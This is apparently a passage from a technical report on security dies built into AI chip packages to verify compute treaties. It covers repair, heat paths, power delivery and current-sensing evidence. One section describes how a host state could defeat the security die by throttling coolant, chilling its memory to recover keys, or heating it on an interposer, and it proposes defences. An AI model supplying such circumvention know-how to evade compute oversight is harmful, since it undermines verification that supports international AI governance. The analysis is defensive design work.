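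A flaw in fixed circuits is much harder to correct. If the security die is bonded, the host state has to replace the whole package, at the enormous cost that Baker and colleagues calculated for flaws inside AI chips. If it is on the interposer, technicians might be able to replace it alone, if they could melt its joints without damaging the nearby memory. Even if this worked reliably, 100 supervised teams each repairing ten packages a day would need about 11 years to repair four million packages. Repair might therefore be practical for a few thousand packages, but not for the world's AI chips.

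In new packages, a corrected security die could use the same place and link on the interposer, with no change to the compute die. A corrected bonded die could also leave the compute die unchanged if its pads stayed in the same positions. The interposer has a greater advantage when the correction requires a new signal from the compute die, because a gateway die may already receive that signal, while a bonded die may need a new tap.

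Repairs also conflict with bypass resistance, because the host state could secretly try any procedure that a supervised team can perform. Aarne and Petrie suggest that security devices log when they lose power, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps. A security die that is easy to replace would need checks like this throughout its life.

The parties could prepare for flaws by including several security processors from different manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three and letting the majority decide. If one design proved faulty, the other two could keep working until the package wore out. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors also give a saboteur more chances to interfere with the chip. An interposer has room for three small dies, but bonding all three to the compute die would create three permanent joints, any of which could fail.

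Designers could also put the parts most likely to need changes outside the package. Some servers have a plug-in management module that operators can replace without replacing the circuit board. Petrie and Aarne consider this module a possible location for the security processor but warn that an attacker could more easily feed it false data there, because the module is not on the main data path. A security die in the package could collect and sign the measurements while a replaceable module checked them against the treaty's rules. The permanent die would then be simpler and less likely to contain a flaw, and the parties could replace the module without touching the AI chip.

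## Heat and power delivery

Heat does not rule out bonding a security die to an AI compute die. In a simple calculation using recently measured values, a security die on top makes the compute die about 5 °C hotter, while one underneath makes almost no difference. But a full-size security die underneath has to carry the compute die's entire supply current. In either position, the security die runs about as hot as the compute die, and the host state partly controls that temperature.

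### The path from the transistors to the cooler

Every layer between the compute die's transistors and the cooler resists the flow of heat, so the transistors have to be hotter than the coolant. If the heat flows straight up, the temperature difference is

Δ*T* = *q* × (*t*<sub>1</sub>/*k*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>/*k*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R*)

Here *q* is the heat flux, the power per unit area. Each *t* is a layer's thickness, and each *k* is its thermal conductivity. *R* is the extra thermal resistance where layers meet.

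Suppose the compute die gives off 800 watts from 800 square millimetres, or 1 watt per square millimetre. The temperature difference across a layer, in degrees, is then its thickness in micrometres divided by its thermal conductivity in watts per metre-kelvin. For 700 micrometres of silicon with a conductivity of 127, the difference is 5.5 degrees.

That conductivity comes from *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026). The team polished and cut through a face-to-face stack and measured its layers with lasers. The bond had a conductivity of more than 9, but the thin wiring layers had only 1 to 3, probably because heat has to cross many boundaries between metal and insulator.

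The table uses a value of 2 for the wiring, and the thicknesses of the wiring and the bond come from Guo's model. The 30 degrees for the cooler is an assumption.

| Layer in the compute die's heat path | Security die beside | Security die underneath | Security die on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler and the heat-conducting material under it | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Silicon, 700 micrometres | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
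| Compute die's wiring, 5 micrometres | – | – | 2.5 |
| Bond, 3 micrometres | – | – | 0.3 |
| Security die's wiring, 5 micrometres | – | – | 2.5 |
| Total rise above the coolant, in degrees | 35.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 |

A security die is in the heat's path only if it sits on top of the compute die. The compute die then lies face up, so the heat crosses both dies' wiring before it reaches any thick silicon. That wiring accounts for 5 of the 5.3 degrees that this placement adds. The increase would be about 4 to 10 degrees across the range of conductivities that Guo and colleagues measured in thin wiring.

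The operator could offset a 5-degree rise by supplying coolant 5 degrees colder. Otherwise, the compute die would have to use about 13 percent less power to stay at its old temperature. Its speed would fall by less than 13 percent, because running more slowly also lets the chip use a lower voltage, which saves more power.

The temperature rise is smaller for a compute die that receives power through its back. Such a die already lies face up beneath a piece of blank silicon, so its heat already crosses its own wiring. Replacing the blank silicon with a security die would add little thermal resistance beyond that of the security die's wiring, which would raise the temperature by about 2.5 degrees.

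### How much the bond itself matters

Two groups of measurements differ on how well a hybrid bond conducts heat. Chen and colleagues measured a six-die stack in which copper filled 4 percent of the bond on one side and 25 percent on the other. They found conductivities of 1.14 to 1.75 W/m·K on the sparse side and 1.76 to 4.34 W/m·K on the dense side. If the copper had carried heat as well as a solid block does, the conductivities would have been about 20 and 100 W/m·K.

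The disagreement hardly affects the example, because either bond would raise the temperature much less than the wiring does. At 1 watt per square millimetre, the bond in Chen's sample, which was only 1 micrometre thick in total, would add about half a degree, compared with 0.3 degrees for the thicker bond that Guo and colleagues measured.

The surface where the two insulators meet matters even less. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process*, joined two oxide-coated wafers and found almost no difference in thermal resistance between spots with and without a join. They estimate that the join resists heat no more than 9.2 nanometres of oxide would, which would add less than a hundredth of a degree in the example.

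These results apply to sound bonds. Air conducts heat about 50 times worse than oxide, so a gap only 0.1 micrometres high could add roughly 4 degrees if the heat had no way around it. A security die with temperature sensors might detect that rise if somebody had separated the dies and rejoined them badly, although nobody appears to have tested this as a tamper check.

Guo and colleagues found that isolated copper pads conduct heat about as well as connected ones. The dummy pads that manufacturers add for polishing therefore help with cooling too. The security die could have few working taps without making the bond conduct heat much less well.

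Adding more TSVs to a die would not make it easier to cool, because the copper in them had a thermal conductivity of about 72 W/m·K, well below that of the surrounding silicon.

### Hot spots and small dies

The example assumes even heating, but real compute dies have busy blocks that give off far more heat than the average. With a security die on top, a block with three times the average heat flux would have up to three times the added temperature rise, or about 16 degrees. The actual increase would be lower because some heat spreads sideways.

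Stacking can make it harder for heat to spread sideways from a hot spot. In an ordinary package, the hot spot sits directly against thick silicon, which carries heat sideways quickly. If the security die is on top, the heat first has to pass through the wiring and the bond. Guo and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a tiny hot spot in the lower die that gave off 20 times as much heat per unit of area as its surroundings. Replacing the silicon with diamond, which conducts heat about 16 times better, lowered the peak temperature only slightly more than replacing it with silicon carbide did, because the heat still had to pass through the wiring and bond. Wiring layers that conducted heat better also lowered the peak.

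If a security die covers only part of the compute die beneath it, the manufacturer has to surround it with filler silicon of the same height, because a cooler needs a flat surface. AMD did this in its first desktop processors with stacked cache. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's 9800X3D*, the company thinned the processor die to about 20 micrometres and put a memory die on top, with two pieces of plain silicon beside it. The plain silicon covered the processor's cores, and the thermal resistance it added was the design's biggest weakness.

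The circuits below a small security die would be hotter than those below the filler. Another layer of wiring above them would add 2.5 degrees, and the security die's own heat would add more. If the 50-square-millimetre security die imagined earlier used 6 watts, its heat would add at most 4 degrees, making the circuits below it at most about 7 degrees warmer than their surroundings. At 20 watts, which is conceivable for a die from an old factory, the security die's heat alone could add 14 degrees.

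A small security die underneath the compute die also warms the circuits next to it, but it does not affect their path to the cooler. Whether the security die sits above or below, designers would want to keep it away from the busiest arithmetic units. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) explains that the main danger in stacked logic is hot spots lining up across dies. It cites an analysis of a commercial processor in which simply folding the design into layers made the chip hotter, while carefully dividing its functions avoided much of the increase.

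The designers of a bonded security die would need a map of where the compute die gives off heat, so that the two dies' hot spots don't line up. That map would reveal about as much as a list of taps. The compute die's designer could instead reserve a cool area and guarantee that its heat flux would stay below a set limit. A security die on the interposer doesn't require sharing this information, although Barua and colleagues point out that heat still passes sideways between neighbouring dies through the interposer and the lid.

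### The warning from stacked memory

Imec simulated a GPU with high-bandwidth memory stacked on top and found that the GPU's peak temperature reached 141.7°C during AI training, too hot for either the GPU or the memory to work (*Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures*, Silicon Semiconductor, 2025). With the memory beside the GPU on an interposer and the same cooling, the peak was 69.1°C.

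The researchers then merged memory stacks, improved the silicon that conducts heat through the package, and cooled the package from both sides. They also halved the GPU's clock speed, which lowered the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C, a target based on the memory's needs, but made training 28 percent slower. Together, these changes lowered the peak to 70.8°C.

imec's model is a much harsher case than one security die. It put four memory stacks on the GPU, each containing twelve dies, and all the cooling was above them. If each memory die added a layer of wiring and a bond like those in the worked example, twelve would add about 34 degrees at 1 watt per square millimetre. The memory also gives off heat of its own, and microbumps joined the stacks to the GPU. The solder and resin in a microbump layer conduct heat poorly, and the layer is much thicker than a hybrid bond. A single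 security die with a hybrid bond avoids most of these layers.

imec's researchers argue that the slower GPUs are worthwhile because stacking fits four of them in a package, which delivers more computation for the space. A security die brings no such gain, so the chip's owner would get nothing in return for any lost speed. A 28 percent loss would exceed even the 20 percent cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept with high-level political support.

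### Sending the supply current through the security die

Putting the security die under the compute die solves most of the cooling problem, but a full-size security die has to carry the compute die's supply and return current through its TSVs. A compute die that uses 800 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,000 amperes.

The losses need not be large. A copper TSV that is 5 micrometres wide and 50 long has a resistance of about 0.043 ohms. With 10,000 of them carrying current up and another 10,000 carrying it back, each TSV carries 0.1 amperes. The total resistance is then about 8.7 millionths of an ohm. The voltage drops by 8.7 millivolts, or about 1 percent, and the TSVs give off

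1,000² × 0.0000087 ≈ 9 watts

That is more heat than the security die's own circuits might produce, but only about 1 percent of the compute die's heat. More TSVs would reduce it. The security die's wiring would add to the losses, and its designers would have to keep sudden changes in the compute die's current from disturbing the security die's circuits.

AMD moved the memory die from above the processor die to below it in the 9800X3D, a desktop processor. Chips and Cheese reports that this removed the filler silicon and lowered the thermal resistance considerably. But the memory die then needed extra power wiring under the processor cores, and the processor's link to the rest of the package had to pass through the memory die.

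The old design also limited the processor's voltage, because the stacked memory could not tolerate more than 1.2 volts. The new one allows 1.4 volts, the same as a comparable processor without stacked memory. A security die made with a different process could impose a similar limit if it shared the compute die's power supply, so it should probably have its own. Stacking still reduces the new processor's top clock speed, which is 300 megahertz below that of its unstacked counterpart.

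*TensorPool* (2026) proposes the same general layout for a two-die processor for mobile networks, with heat leaving through the top die and power entering through the back of the bottom one. Its designers expect the temperature to be manageable, citing earlier studies, but the processor would give off only 0.3 watts per square millimetre, less than a third of the heat flux in the example above.

Carrying the current is useful for treaty verification because the security die could measure the small voltage drop across its own TSVs and calculate how much current the compute die was drawing. The studies of supply current showed that this reveals a good deal about the type of work. The compute die's designer could not falsify the reading without changing the actual current, and an attacker outside the package would find it harder to tamper with this measurement than with a sensor on the server's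 circuit board.

A small security die underneath would miss most of this evidence because the current would flow around it. The part of the compute die directly above a 50-square-millimetre security die would need only about 60 amperes if it drew the average current for its area.

### What heat does to the security die

With coolant at 40°C, the compute die in the example runs at about 76°C if the security die is beside or underneath it, and at about 81°C if it is on top. A security die underneath would be at about 76°C or slightly more, because its heat has to leave through the compute die. One on top would also be at about 76°C, rather than 81°C, because it is closer to the cooler than the compute die's transistors are. The security die's own heat could add a few degrees in either position.

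A security die on the interposer could be much cooler than one bonded to the compute die. Its own 6 watts alone would warm it to only about 44°C, though heat from the compute die would raise that temperature further.

Temperatures can also vary widely within one stack. Gamers Nexus' *We test the 9800X3D's frequency, thermals, gaming performance, efficiency, and more* measured about 77°C for the processor die but just over 50°C for its largest cache, in a room at 21°C. That cache is split between the two dies, so the lower figure is not the temperature of the die underneath alone. Still, it suggests that circuits next to a low-activity part of a processor can stay fairly cool.

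Ordinary logic can work at these temperatures, but heat makes transistors leak more current and can slow them down, and the leakage produces more heat. Heat also leaves memory cells with less margin for error, makes sensors drift, and changes the speed of a simple on-chip clock. The clock's speed matters if the security die times the compute die's answers to random challenges. A clock running 5 percent slow would record a 105-millisecond answer as taking about 100 milliseconds.

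The host state could cause such errors on purpose, because it controls the coolant and the compute die's workload. It could restrict the coolant's flow during a heavy workload to try to make the security die miscount, reset or lose its records. An attacker could also chill the security die's memory so that it holds its contents for some time after losing power, and use that time to recover a secret key that should have been lost.

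Bonding limits heat attacks because it keeps the two dies at nearly the same temperature, so the host state cannot greatly overheat the security die without also overheating the compute die, which it needs. If the parties design the security die to keep working well above the temperature at which the compute die fails, the attack should achieve little. On an interposer, an attacker could remove the heat-conducting material above the security die alone, or warm that die with a small heater, without damaging the compute die.

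No published study appears to have tested either attack on a security die of this kind. The die could use fairly ordinary defences, such as including its temperature in its signed reports, correcting its clock for temperature and comparing the clock with a second one that responds to heat differently. It could also erase its keys by overwriting them, so that cold memory would not preserve them. If the temperature left the agreed range, inspectors could treat the period as a gap in the record. The range would need to be wide enough that a broken cooling pump did not look like cheating.

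Heat can also serve as evidence. A grid of temperature sensors on a bonded security die would show which parts of the compute die were busy, without relying on any tap. The readings would be blurred and slow to change, and they would not reveal which calculation was running. But a block of arithmetic units that the designer had left untapped would still warm the silicon next to it when it ran. A security die on the interposer could not detect this heat pattern. The host state might object that the pattern also reveals something about its workloads.

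### What manufacturers stack today

Manufacturers already stack dies in high-performance processors, but they usually put the hottest die on top and something cooler below. Fujitsu's Monaka, for example, has its memory dies underneath. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Fujitsu avoid stacking logic on logic because of heat and complexity. Yet Broadcom had promoted the idea, suggesting that customers split a compute chip and bond one logic die face-to-face on another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*.

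Broadcom (2026) announced in February that it had begun shipping the first 2-nanometre chip built on that platform. Converge Digest linked the chip to Monaka and expected further products to move towards production in the second half of the year. Intel has also been shipping a server processor with hybrid bonding since the first half of 2026, according to *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). High-bandwidth memory, however, will stay on microbumps for the current generation.

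AMD's MI455X AI accelerator keeps the stacked layout of the MI300. Its eight compute dies sit on two larger dies that contain the connecting network, a shared cache and the memory controllers, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. These lower dies are logic, but they do less intensive work than the compute dies. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* confirms that hybrid bonds join the two layers and gives a memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second.

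All of that memory traffic goes through the lower dies, so AMD has shown that a die underneath an AI processor can handle the processor's power and memory traffic while the processor stays close to the cooler. A security die that only monitored the traffic would probably give off much less heat than AMD's lower dies. However, AMD makes its lower dies with a 3-nanometre process, and used a 6-nanometre one for the previous generation. A security die that relayed all the memory traffic might also need a fairly advanced factory, which rival states would find harder to supervise than an old one.

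ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia, unlike AMD, does not stack its compute dies on other logic in Rubin. A bonded security die would therefore be a bigger change for Nvidia than for AMD. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) reports that Raptor, the second-generation AI chip from the start-up d-Matrix, has stacked memory below the compute logic.
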